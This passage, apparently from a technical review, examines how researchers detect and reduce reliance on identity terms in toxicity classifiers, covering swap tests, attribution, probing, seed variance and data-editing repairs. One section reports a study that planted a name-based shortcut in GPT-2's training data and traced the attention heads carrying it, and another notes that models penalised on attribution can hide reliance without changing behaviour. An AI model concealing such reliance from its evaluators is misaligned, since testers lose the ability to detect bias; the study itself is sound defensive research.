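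Comparing unrelated models is even harder. Suppose model B represents every word with numbers twice as large as model A's and applies weights half as large to them. The two models give identical outputs for every text, so a swap test shows no difference between them. But B's gradients are half the size of A's, and a tester who relied on the gradient norm would conclude that B depends on "gay" half as much. A higher attribution score in a more accurate model is therefore weak evidence for (b) unless a swap test also supports it.

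The team's swap tests do provide some evidence on (b). For the normally trained models and the basic prompts on Civil Comments, the table gives accuracy and the average change in probability, in percentage points, after a swap:

| Model | Gender: accuracy | Gender: change | Religion: accuracy | Religion: change | Race: accuracy | Race: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 88.3% | 0.60 | 85.2% | 1.55 | 78.5% | 2.56 |
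| BERT | 88.1% | 0.66 | 85.9% | 1.27 | 78.4% | 3.17 |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.8% | 2.41 | 77.5% | 3.32 | 69.6% | 2.55 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 74.6% | 2.94 | 71.3% | 3.83 | 63.8% | 2.13 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.2% | 3.40 | 66.3% | 4.74 | 59.3% | 3.27 |

For gender and religion, more accurate models reacted less to the swap, without exception. For race there was no clear order. These results count against (b), but the largest differences are between fine-tuned and prompted models, and the team did not subtract a paraphrase baseline.

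Gaps in error rates were harder to predict. Neither attribution nor validation-set gaps ranked the versions by test-set gap better than chance. A tester who picks the model with the smallest gap on a few hundred comments may therefore do no better than picking at random.

### Training a model to ignore identity terms

Attribution was more useful as a training signal. Wang and colleagues added a penalty for high attribution to identity terms to the usual loss:

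$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{attribution}}$$

The researchers chose $\alpha$ by balancing accuracy against fairness on validation data. The gap between groups in the rate of missed toxic comments narrowed most consistently. In BERT, a penalty based on integrated gradients cut this gap for race from 8.9 to 2.1 points, while accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.0%. But the false-positive gap was 3.3 points, compared with 1.0 for the ordinary model, even when they selected the version with that gap in mind.

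Penalising a model during training for high attribution scores on protected attributes can also make those scores less informative, since the model may learn to keep them low without changing its behaviour. After this training, occlusion and most norm-based methods still identified biased predictions, but attention-based methods became much worse at it, especially when the penalty used attention. A tester should therefore avoid the attribution method that the developers used in the penalty.

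### When explanations vary

Attributions can differ between models that are equally accurate and give the same answers. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 models per task that differed only in their random seeds, then compared attributions from equally accurate models on texts that all the models classified alike. When the name "John" or "James" determined the class, the attributions were almost identical. When one class contained "John" and the other had a random word in its place, attributions for the class without the name were less stable. Attribution scores only the words in a text, so it can't highlight a word whose absence decided the label.

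On real texts, attributions were less stable for separating news from opinion (about 96% accuracy) than astrophysics from mathematics (99.8%). Comparing only one trained copy of each classifier could therefore mistake the effect of a seed for a difference between the classifiers. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) cautions that differing attributions don't prove that two models work differently inside.

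The quality of attributions can also depend on the gender in the text. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) applied six attribution methods to five language models, including BERT and GPT-2. It used seven measures of how faithfully the scores reflect the model, how stable they are under small changes to the input and how simple they are to read. One measure of faithfulness is how far the prediction falls when the highest-scoring words are removed.

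Of 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, method, measure and random seed, 72.4% showed a statistically significant difference between male and female texts. In 54.8% the difference was also at least 0.2 standard deviations, which is usually considered small but not negligible. The differences also appeared in models that the team trained from scratch on balanced pairs of sentences, so biased pretraining can't be the only cause.

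Those balanced pairs came from a task that required the model to identify the gender in a sentence, so gendered words mattered far more than they should in toxicity detection. The differences were less frequent when gender had a weaker influence on the label. Still, a higher attribution for "she" than for "he" may only mean that the method describes the model's use of one word more accurately than its use of the other. More faithful methods are also not necessarily better at finding bias. In Wang and colleagues' tests on BERT, the method that did best on standard measures of faithfulness had a correlation of only 0.40 with the swap results.

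### Finding proxies with a second model

A classifier that no longer reacts to "Muslim" may still react to "quran". *Discovering and Mitigating Indirect Bias in Attention-Based Model Explanations* (Haque, Xu and Yuan, 2024) presents a way to find such proxies without a word list. The method trains a helper model on the same texts to predict the protected attribute, such as whether a comment is about men or women. It then checks whether the classifier and the helper give the most attention to the same words.

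For each model, they add up the attention that each word receives and select the top $k$ per cent of words. If $W_f$ is the classifier's set and $W_g$ is the helper's, the overlap is

$$J_k = \frac{|W_f \cap W_g|}{|W_f \cup W_g|}$$

Suppose the classifier's top three words are "men", "jealous" and "dominance", and the helper's are "men", "priesthood" and "female". They share one of five distinct words, so the overlap is 0.2. Haque and colleagues repeat this for many values of $k$ and take the area under the resulting curve, which can range from 0 to 1.

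Ordinary DistilBERT classifiers had areas of 0.71 to 0.72 on toxic comments, book reviews and hate speech. In the book reviews, the protected attribute was the reviewer's gender, which most reviews didn't state, so a swap test would have missed most of any bias. In the hate-speech data, resampling the training examples cut the gap in true-positive rates between texts about black people and texts about white people from 18.1 to 1.6 points. The area barely changed, from 0.717 to 0.709. Adding a penalty for attention patterns that resembled the helper's lowered the area to 0.525, and accuracy fell from 94.0% to 91.6%.

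If two unrelated lists each contained a random share $k$ of a long text's words, they would overlap by about $k/(2-k)$, which gives a curve with an area of 0.39. Haque and colleagues use a higher threshold, treating a curve near the diagonal, with an area of about 0.5, as free of indirect bias. Even the corrected classifiers were above 0.39. Some of the overlap may have nothing to do with protected attributes, since both models could attend to the same punctuation or common words. Training a second helper on an unrelated attribute would show how much overlap to expect without indirect bias. The method also requires a helper accurate enough to identify real proxies.

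Attention is uncertain evidence. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers greatly changed attention patterns without changing the predictions. The overlapping words may therefore not affect the output, and the tester has to edit them to find out. Ravuru and Srivastava automate a similar check. A language model proposes patterns as short computer-readable rules, a statistical test identifies those linked to a label, and small edits show which of them affect the classifier.

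### Tracing a shortcut inside the model

Attention heads are components of a language model that move information from one word's position to another's. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted a shortcut in film reviews to find out which heads carried it, in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*. One actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. The names occurred in about 0.3% of the training reviews.

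They trained GPT-2 to classify the reviews, and it classified 77% of test reviews correctly with the original names. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84.1% to 54.3% when the name linked to negative reviews was inserted, and accuracy on negative reviews fell from 69.9% to 33.4% when the name linked to positive reviews was inserted. Identity terms can be as common as these names, as "gay" is in Dixon and colleagues' Wikipedia comments. But each planted name always matched its label, and a weaker link lowered accuracy less. When each name appeared in 0.1% of reviews and matched the label 80% of the time, accuracy on mismatched reviews fell by about 4 points.

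To locate the shortcut, the team ran the model on a review with the planted name and again with a random name. They copied the output of one component from the second run into the first and measured how much the prediction changed. A few attention heads in the last layers had the largest effect. Early layers appeared to retrieve information associated with the name, and these heads carried it to the position where the model predicted the label.

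Head-based Token Attribution turns this finding into a score for each word. It first selects the set $\mathcal{H}$ of heads that most affect the choice between the two labels. The score for word $i$ is then

$$\mathrm{HTA}_i = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{H}} A_{h,i}\, D_{h,i}$$

where $A_{h,i}$ is the attention that head $h$ pays to the word, and $D_{h,i}$ is how strongly the information it would take from that word favours one label, in log-odds. If a head pays 0.6 of its attention to an actor's name and the information there favours "positive" by 5, the name scores 3. If the same head pays 0.1 to "boring", which favours "negative" by 4, that word scores only −0.4.

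The scores separated planted names from random ones about as well as LIME, an established method, but needed one run of the model per text instead of 3,000. Switching off the selected heads reduced the average loss caused by a mismatched name from 30 points to 6, and changed accuracy on the original reviews by less than a point. The experiment covered only actors' names. Eshuijs and colleagues also warn that the method could mislead when a model gathers a whole sentence's meaning at its final full stop, because it would then attribute the sentence's influence to the full stop.

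### Recognising a group and stereotyping it

A model can recognise a group without treating it differently. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tested recognition and stereotyping separately in Gemma-2, a family of general language models from Google. They tested recognition by asking the models to match names to a race or gender, and stereotyping by asking them to match professions to a race or gender. The 9-billion-parameter model identified the race associated with a name 94.9% of the time, compared with 61.8% for the 2-billion-parameter model. For gender, the figures were 87.3% and 80.8%.

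Better recognition in a larger model shows only that the model has learned more about names, so it doesn't support (b). Shan and Mueller tested whether the larger model's stereotyping depended on the same internal features as its recognition. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. They switched off the features that contributed most to the name answers, up to 100 per layer, and measured recognition and stereotyping again.

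For race, stereotyping fell by 34.2% and accuracy on names by 2.1%. For gender, stereotyping fell by 6.1% and accuracy rose by 0.8%. The measure of stereotyping is the divergence of the model's answers $P$ from an even split $R$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,R) = \sum_{c} P(c)\,\ln\frac{P(c)}{R(c)}$$

If a model assigned a profession to men 90% of the time, a 6.1% reduction in this measure would lower the share only to about 89%. The gender result is therefore weak evidence that the two abilities are separate. The race result is stronger, but it depended on how the researchers selected the features. Some selections reduced race bias only slightly while harming recognition, and another increased race bias by more than 95%.

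### Why presence does not show use

Researchers often look for a protected attribute inside a model with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the attribute from the model's internal activity. Suppose that this activity consists of two numbers, $g$ for gender and $t$ for hostility, and that the toxicity score is

$$s = 0 \cdot g + 1 \cdot t$$

A probe that reads $g$ will identify the gender every time, yet changing $g$ never changes the score. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) acknowledges that its results show that a probe can recover nationality, but not that the model uses it. A comparison based on probes could also wrongly favour (b), because a better model may represent everything more clearly, including attributes it does not use.

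Real models also encode information that has little effect on their output. *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026) found that a language model's internal activity encoded the gender of the name at the end of a prompt, but the name did not affect the replies. Phrasing more common among women, such as "maybe" and "isn't it?", acted as a proxy for gender and led to simpler, less formal replies. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) examined a model that simulated survey respondents. The model's internal differences between groups partly matched those in real surveys, but swapping a respondent's whole identity changed its predictions by less than 2% of their error.

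A failed probe is equally inconclusive, because its result depends on the texts as well as the model. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) describes a probe that had an AUC of 0.70 on a realistic set of sentences but 0.55, close to guessing, on a smaller set with fewer mentions of gender.

Information that barely affects a model's output in one task can still matter in another. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that changing a user's race or gender altered a model's internal estimate of the user's expertise but hardly changed the measured output. In other tasks, the same internal representations influenced the output. A developer who fine-tunes a model for a new task therefore has to repeat the swap test on that task.

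## Choosing a model, and what removing the reliance costs

A developer choosing among several high-scoring classifiers needs to know whether the differences between them are larger than chance would produce, and whether removing a biased classifier's reliance on identity terms would make it less accurate.

### Equal scores, unequal bias

Retraining a model can greatly change its gender bias while barely changing its test score. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, pretrained BERT-large five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times per task, changing only the random seed. The two tasks were rating how similar two sentences are in meaning and identifying whom a pronoun refers to.

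To measure bias in the first task, they compared "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and then with "a man is walking", and recorded the difference between the two similarity scores. They did the same for other professions and calculated the correlation between these differences and the share of women in each profession in US employment statistics, with 0 meaning no link. For pronouns, they measured how much the model's probabilities changed when the pronoun changed gender.

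| Task | Test score, 100 models | Gender correlation, 100 models | Rank correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | 0.87 to 0.90 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Pronouns | 0.960 to 0.965 | 0.26 to 0.51 | 0.08 |

An earlier study found gender correlations from 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of pronoun model, so changing the seed alone produced about as wide a spread as changing the type of model.

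The weak link between score and bias counts against version (b), the claim that top-scoring models rely on identity terms more than weaker ones do. But the scores are so close together that this is poor evidence about models whose accuracies differ by ten points. Also, the measure is a correlation, so it captures the pattern of the differences but not their size. Halving every difference would leave it unchanged.

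D'Amour and colleagues call the problem underspecification, meaning that many different models do equally well on the ordinary test. Among 20 fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model, the largest pattern of disagreement accounted for 22% of the variation in their similarity scores. At its extremes, this pattern corresponded to stereotypes about professions, such as whether "a man" could be a nurse or a receptionist. Copies from the same pretraining run also tended to have similar gender correlations in the pronoun task, so a developer who fine-tunes one downloaded model many times will see only part of the possible variation.

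*Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (Webster, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compared pretrained models, averaging five training runs for each. The models did a similar pronoun task and also identified occupations from biographies. For the biographies, the gender slope is how steeply the accuracy gap between women and men rises with the share of women in an occupation.

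| Model | Pronouns: F1 | Pronouns: gender correlation | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: gender slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-base | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| ALBERT-large | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.37 |
| BERT-small | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| BERT-medium | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| BERT-base | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.34 |
| BERT-large | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.29 |

The two ALBERT models did equally well on pronouns, but their gender correlations differed by far more than repeated runs of either model did. On biographies, the two models were almost identical. The BERT results on (b) are also inconsistent between tasks. On pronouns, the two weakest models had the lowest gender correlations, while on biographies the slope fell as accuracy rose. A developer can't assume that a bias result from one task holds on another, even for the same pretrained model.

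### Comparing candidates over repeated runs

Published comparisons often report a margin of error that reflects only the choice of test examples, not how much the result would change if the developer trained the model again. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a comparison of training recipes, found that the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large as the usual margin allowed for.

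Results for a single group can vary even more. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compared six copies of a speech-recognition model that differed only in their random seeds. For Black speakers, the group the model served worst, the spread between copies was 2.7 times as wide as the interval calculated from a single run. Text classifiers can also vary between copies, as DeBERTa-large did in Baldini and colleagues' comparison.

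Accuracy can be stable across training runs when other measures are not. *Persuasion Index* (2026) reports ten training runs of RoBERTa on each of several datasets. On one dataset, the standard deviation was 2.2 percentage points for accuracy but 25.6 for recall, the share of positive examples that the classifier caught. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) tested five random seeds for training, including the popular choice of 42, on standard language tasks and found none that was consistently better.

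Averaging over runs helps. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that bias scores varied moderately between three seeds, but that their averages followed the pattern of the fully fine-tuned model closely. (It studied cognitive biases, the kind that distort human judgement, and not bias against groups.)

Suppose a developer trains two invented toxicity classifiers, A and B, five times each:

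| Run | A: accuracy | A: false-positive gap | B: accuracy | B: false-positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.2% | 13 points | 91.5% | 3 points |
| 2 | 91.4% | 9 points | 92.1% | 5 points |
| 3 | 92.5% | 12 points | 91.3% | 2 points |
| 4 | 91.9% | 15 points | 91.9% | 7 points |
| 5 | 92.0% | 11 points | 91.2% | 3 points |
| Average | 92.0% | 12 points | 91.6% | 4 points |
| Standard deviation | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

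A would rank first on a leaderboard. But if the developer had trained each model only once, B would have scored higher in 5 of the 25 possible pairings of runs. A's gap is larger than B's in all 25 pairings.

The standard error of the difference between two averages is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_A^2}{5}+\frac{s_B^2}{5}}$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the standard deviations. For accuracy this is about 0.25 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval for A's lead of roughly −0.2 to 1.0 points. The lead could be zero. For the false-positive gap, the interval runs from about 5 to 11 points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

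Even if A's lead in accuracy is real, it may not be worth having. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 comments, 500 are harmless and mention the affected group, and A and B wrongly flag harmless comments about the comparison group equally often. B wrongly flags 40 fewer of the 500 but makes 40 more mistakes overall, so it makes 80 more mistakes on the other comments. A developer should choose B unless those other mistakes are unusually harmful, since A's overall lead of 40 may not be real.

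If the assumption about the comparison group is wrong, B's gap could be small because B wrongly flags many comments about every group. The developer should therefore check each group's false-positive rate as well as the gap, and the share of toxic comments that each model misses.

The averages are for choosing between models, but users will use one trained copy. D'Amour and colleagues advise treating any single result of this kind as a fact about that copy, not about its architecture. The developer has to test the chosen copy on fresh data, because the smallest gap among five copies is probably small partly by luck.

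### A test set without the correlation

Using a link between identity and toxicity raises a classifier's score on an ordinary test set. To find out how much of the score depends on that link, the developer can build a second test set without it, in which the proportion of toxic comments is the same for each group mentioned and for comments that mention no group.

In *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, Elsafoury and Katsigiannis (2023) built a balanced set from 21,000 Civil Comments comments for groups within the same category, such as race. They replaced the identity words so that comments about white people, for example, also appeared in versions about black and Asian people. In the original comments, 27% of those about black people and 7% of those about Asian people were toxic. In the balanced set, the share was 20% for every racial group.

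The balanced set changed the apparent bias of three fine-tuned models. Of 27 gaps between groups, 19 became smaller and 8 became larger. The gap in how often BERT caught toxic comments about men and women fell from 11.1 to 3.6 points, while RoBERTa's gap for religion rose from 3.0 to 16.0. Differences between the comments about each group had therefore affected the original gaps, sometimes making a model look more biased than it was and sometimes less.

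Suppose A falls from 92.0% to 86% on a balanced set and B falls from 91.6% to 90%. Some of each drop may be due to the new texts being harder. But A's larger drop suggests that more of its original score depended on the correlation, so A is the riskier choice for a forum where people write about identity differently.

### Good calibration is no protection

Developers may also prefer a classifier whose confidence they can trust. A well-calibrated classifier is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the mismatch:

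$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of predictions, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in the bin.

A classifier can achieve a low error while relying entirely on a shortcut. About 90 of 160 test comments containing "gay" are toxic, as estimated from Dixon and colleagues' data. A classifier that gave all 160 a toxicity probability of 56% would be perfectly calibrated on them, even though it ignored every other word.

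In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2024) fine-tuned five models on each of eight tasks. They counted a prediction as relying on a shortcut if the words with the highest attributions were also among the 5% most strongly linked to the predicted label. When BERT sorted news stories by topic, its calibration error was only 0.01, yet 97% of its predictions counted as relying on shortcuts.

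Bihani and Rayz conclude that better-calibrated models tend to rely on shortcuts more. Their figures don't support this as a general rule, because the models relied on shortcuts almost as often in hate-speech detection, where they were poorly calibrated, with calibration errors of 0.36 to 0.48. Their definition of a shortcut is also broad enough to include "awesome" in a favourable review, and they did not study identity terms separately. We can safely conclude only that good calibration doesn't rule out reliance on a shortcut.

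### Removing the cue as a test

If a classifier's accuracy depends on identity terms, stopping it from using them should lower its score. But the score may hardly change if other words carry the same information or few test texts contain the terms. It may even rise if the classifier had given the terms more weight than the data supported. If the annotators were biased, as Bansal and Sharma's estimates suggest, a better classifier can have a lower score.

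If removing the reliance lowered accuracy only slightly, that would show that high accuracy does not require it. It would not refute version (c), the claim that optimising for accuracy causes the reliance, because training will make a classifier use a cue that adds only a tenth of a point of accuracy.

### How NLPGuard removes protected words

Greco and colleagues designed NLPGuard to find the protected words that a classifier relies on and then reduce their influence. It has three components:

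1. The explainer runs the classifier on unlabelled texts and uses integrated gradients to list the 400 words with the highest average attributions.
2. The identifier decides which of those words refer to one of the nine characteristics in the UK's Equality Act.
3. The moderator edits the training data to weaken the link between those words and the label. The developer then trains a new classifier on the result.

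For the second step, the team used GPT-3.5-Turbo, which labelled 93 of the 400 words (23%) as protected. Crowdworkers labelled 108, and two experts labelled 72 and 66. The main argument for the method is that a fixed list of 51 identity terms from earlier research would have caught only 9. But the share depends on who does the labelling, and the experts would have put it at about 17% or 18%.

The team tried five ways of editing the Wikipedia comments used for training. The table shows how many of the new classifier's top 400 words are protected, and gives two measures of performance. Weighted F1 combines misses and false alarms for toxic and harmless texts, and gives more weight to the more common class.

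| Edit to the training data | Protected words in top 400 | Weighted F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 0.926 | 0.986 |
| Delete every comment with a protected word | 37 | 0.934 | 0.981 |
| Delete only the protected words | 40 | 0.938 | 0.981 |
| Replace each with a random similar word | 56 | 0.926 | 0.983 |
| Add copies with five similar words | 80 | 0.908 | 0.981 |
| Replace each with a more general term | 51 | 0.927 | 0.983 |

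Deleting whole comments cut the number of protected words by 60% and raised weighted F1 by 0.8 points. Replacing words worked less well, perhaps because the replacements were often protected words themselves.

Greco and colleagues conclude that their method reduces reliance without harming performance. The evidence on performance is mixed, since AUC fell slightly under every edit. Deleting words or comments reduced false alarms, so some of the gain in F1 may come from flagging fewer texts, which a developer could also achieve by raising the cut-off. The original classifier also came from a public software library, whereas the team trained the edited versions, so some of the difference could come from the training set-up. The comparison lacks a fair control, which would retrain the classifier in the same way on unedited data several times.

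The count of protected words is an indirect measure of reliance. A word that drops from 390th place to 410th no longer counts, although its influence has hardly changed. After the team deleted whole comments, 21 of the 37 protected words on the new list had not been on the original one. The team did not run a swap test, which would have measured the change in reliance directly.

These gaps matter because Steed and colleagues found that deleting every comment with an identity term barely changed which terms led to false positives. Both results can be true, because the influence of most terms could shrink while their order stayed the same, and a classifier could keep the associations it learned in pretraining.

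### Performance outside the original data

The reduction was largest on 439,163 company reviews by employees, which are very different from the Wikipedia comments. The original classifier labelled 7,224 of the reviews toxic, and 76 of its 400 most influential words there were protected. After the team deleted the Wikipedia comments that contained those words and retrained the classifier, the number of protected words fell by 79%, to 16.

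Weighted F1 rose from 0.926 to 0.938 and AUC fell from 0.986 to 0.979, but both were measured on the Wikipedia test set. The reviews had no toxicity labels, so nobody knows whether the new classifier was better or worse at judging them. The Wikipedia test set comes from the same distribution as the training data, so testing on it could miss an improvement or a decline on other texts.

Greco and colleagues also tested sentiment classification on 200,000 posts about Indian elections. Deleting whole posts roughly halved the number of protected words in both the positive and negative lists. Deleting only the words removed nearly all the original protected words from the lists, but just as many new ones replaced them. The F1 score was 0.96 in every case.

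Identifying occupations from biographies is a better test of whether accuracy depends on the cue, because gender helps predict some jobs. The nurse classifier relied on gender most, with 11 gendered words in its top 400. Deleting gendered words from the training data reduced that number to 2 and lowered F1 only slightly, from 0.939 to 0.932. F1 changed even less, by at most 0.3 points, for attorneys, journalists and physicians, whose original classifiers had only 2 or 3 gendered words.

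Another method, which erased gender from the model's internal representation, lowered F1 by 11 to 36 points. It also froze the language model and trained only a final layer, so the erasure may not have caused the whole drop.

Deleting words ignores context. It treats "black" in "a new black desk" as a reference to race. It is also a poor fit for hate-speech detection, which depends on knowing whether the target is a protected group.

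### Reducing bias during pretraining

Webster and colleagues tried to reduce gender bias before fine-tuning. One method was to increase dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The other was to pretrain the model on text that included gender-swapped copies of sentences. For BERT-large, the results were:

| Version | Pronouns: F1 | Pronouns: gender correlation | Similarity: score | Similarity: gender correlation |
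|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| More dropout | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Gender-swapped copies | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.06 |

Using swapped copies barely lowered accuracy and greatly reduced the average gender correlation in the similarity task, though the correlation varied widely between runs. More dropout reduced the correlation further on pronouns but lowered accuracy more. Neither method reduced the gender slope on biographies, which was 0.29 for the standard version and 0.32 for the version with swapped copies.

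While the standard model learned the similarity task, its gender correlation rose with its accuracy, as version (c) predicts. But the model pretrained on swapped text reached the same accuracy with less bias, so learning the task well did not require the stereotype. Webster and colleagues recommend choosing, from the models accurate enough for the task, the one with the weakest gender correlations.

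### Edits that backfire

Adding edited examples can make a classifier more accurate and also more likely to flag harmless texts about identity. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, used edits that change the correct label. An editor might turn a sexist tweet into a harmless one by changing as few words as possible. (The gender-swapped copies above do the opposite, changing the identity and keeping the label.)

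The team fine-tuned BERT on original examples alone or on a mixture of original and edited ones. They then tested it on tweets from other datasets that contained identity terms:

| Task and training data | Macro-F1 | Harmless tweets flagged | Hateful or sexist tweets missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, original | 0.57 | 16% | 64% |
| Sexism, with edits | 0.65 | 37% | 33% |
| Hate speech, original | 0.60 | 36% | 44% |
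| Hate speech, with edits | 0.65 | 43% | 24% |

In the sexism test, the classifier trained with edits flagged about 220 more harmless tweets and caught about 365 more sexist ones. A developer who looked only at F1 would prefer it.

The edits themselves may be the reason. If an editor changes "women can't drive" to "people can't drive", the word "women" is the only difference between the sexist version and the harmless one. The classifier may learn that this word alone makes a tweet sexist. Consistent with this, edits to identity words produced the most false alarms on HateCheck. For hate speech, mixing these edits with other kinds, such as adding "not", reduced the false alarms without lowering F1.

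Still, the classifiers trained with edits may simply flag more tweets of every kind. Sen and colleagues did not compare the classifiers at cut-offs that produced the same number of misses, so their results don't show whether those trained with edits rely more on identity or just flag more overall. There was one clear success on HateCheck, where the BERT hate-speech classifier trained with edits wrongly flagged 8% of harmless statements, compared with 24% for the original, and missed fewer hateful ones.

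In *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025) used four methods to make copies of 2,649 Dutch posts with the identities swapped and the labels kept. They then used the copies to fine-tune a Dutch version of BERT. Accuracy rose from 0.75 to between 0.77 and 0.79, and the equalised odds difference fell from 0.53 to between 0.11 and 0.36.

They then inserted 85 identity terms into 17 harmless phrases, such as "hug [term]", and 17 toxic ones, such as "destroy [term]". After retraining, the average difference between verdicts when the term changed fell from 0.36 to 0.011 or less on harmless phrases, but rose from 0.11 to between 0.20 and 0.32 on toxic ones.

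Bauer and colleagues suggest that unrealistic swaps added noise. Some of their methods produced ungrammatical Dutch or phrases such as "coming out as young". A change in how readily the models flag texts could also explain much of the result. If a model flags a toxic phrase with a share $p$ of the terms, two terms chosen at random get different verdicts with probability

$$2p(1-p)$$

A model that flags 94% of the versions has a difference of 0.11, and one that flags 80% has 0.32. On the ordinary test set, the retrained models caught about 80% of offensive posts, down from 91%, and recognised more of the acceptable ones. They may have become less consistent on toxic phrases because they were less likely to flag anything. Whatever the cause, users would see the models remove a threat against one group and leave up the same threat against another.

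The overall average would have hidden this, because it fell from 0.24 to between 0.10 and 0.16. Developers should report swap results for harmless and toxic texts separately.

### Which source of bias to remove

Elsafoury and Katsigiannis tried to find out which source of bias contributes most to unequal errors in toxicity detection. They compared three:

- Representation bias consists of stereotypes that the model learned in pretraining.
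- Selection bias is a difference between groups in the share of training comments that are toxic.
- Overamplification bias arises when training exaggerates differences in how groups appear in the data. They measured it by the difference in the number of comments about each group.

They conclude that overamplification bias matters most, partly because it correlates strongly with error gaps in ALBERT and RoBERTa. Each correlation rests on only three points, one each for gender, race and religion. With three points, unrelated quantities would produce a correlation beyond ±0.98 roughly 13% of the time. Selection and overamplification scores also rank the three attributes in the same order, so the correlations give little basis for separating the effects of the two biases. For BERT, neither bias had any real correlation with the false-positive gap.

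Their removal experiments are more informative. The results for RoBERTa and religion show the pattern most clearly:

| Method | AUC | False-positive gap | True-positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.851 | 0.022 | 0.160 |
| Erase religious associations before fine-tuning | 0.843 | 0.021 | 0.100 |
| Add toxic examples to equalise the toxic share | 0.842 | 0.019 | 0.071 |
| Add identity-swapped copies | 0.873 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
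| Add both toxic examples and swapped copies | 0.825 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Erase religious associations after fine-tuning | 0.523 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Adding identity-swapped copies nearly closed both gaps and raised AUC. It also raised AUC slightly in BERT and ALBERT, and it sharply reduced the average effect of swapping race in all three models. But for race in RoBERTa, the false-positive gap rose from 0.003 to 0.018 and the true-positive gap from 0.011 to 0.038.

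The experiments don't isolate the effect of overamplification. Adding swapped copies equalises the number of comments about each group, the contexts each group appears in and the share of those comments that are toxic, so any of these changes could explain the improvement. The copies also more than doubled the training data.

The rise in AUC needs the same caution. These figures appear to come from the balanced test set, since RoBERTa scored 0.908 on ordinary comments. The researchers built the balanced set with the same kind of swaps as the training data, which favours a model trained on swapped copies. They don't report how the repaired models scored on the ordinary test, so we don't know how much, if at all, the repair lowers a model's leaderboard score.

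Even so, editing the fine-tuning data worked better than erasing stereotypes from the pretrained model. This agrees with Steed and colleagues' finding that such erasure made little difference after fine-tuning. The result is useful to developers who can't afford to pretrain a model, because the fine-tuning data are the part they control.

Erasing the associations after fine-tuning produced perfect equality between religious groups, but an AUC close to that of random guessing. The model treated the groups alike because it flagged almost every comment or almost none. Equality is worth having only if the classifier can still tell toxic comments from harmless ones.
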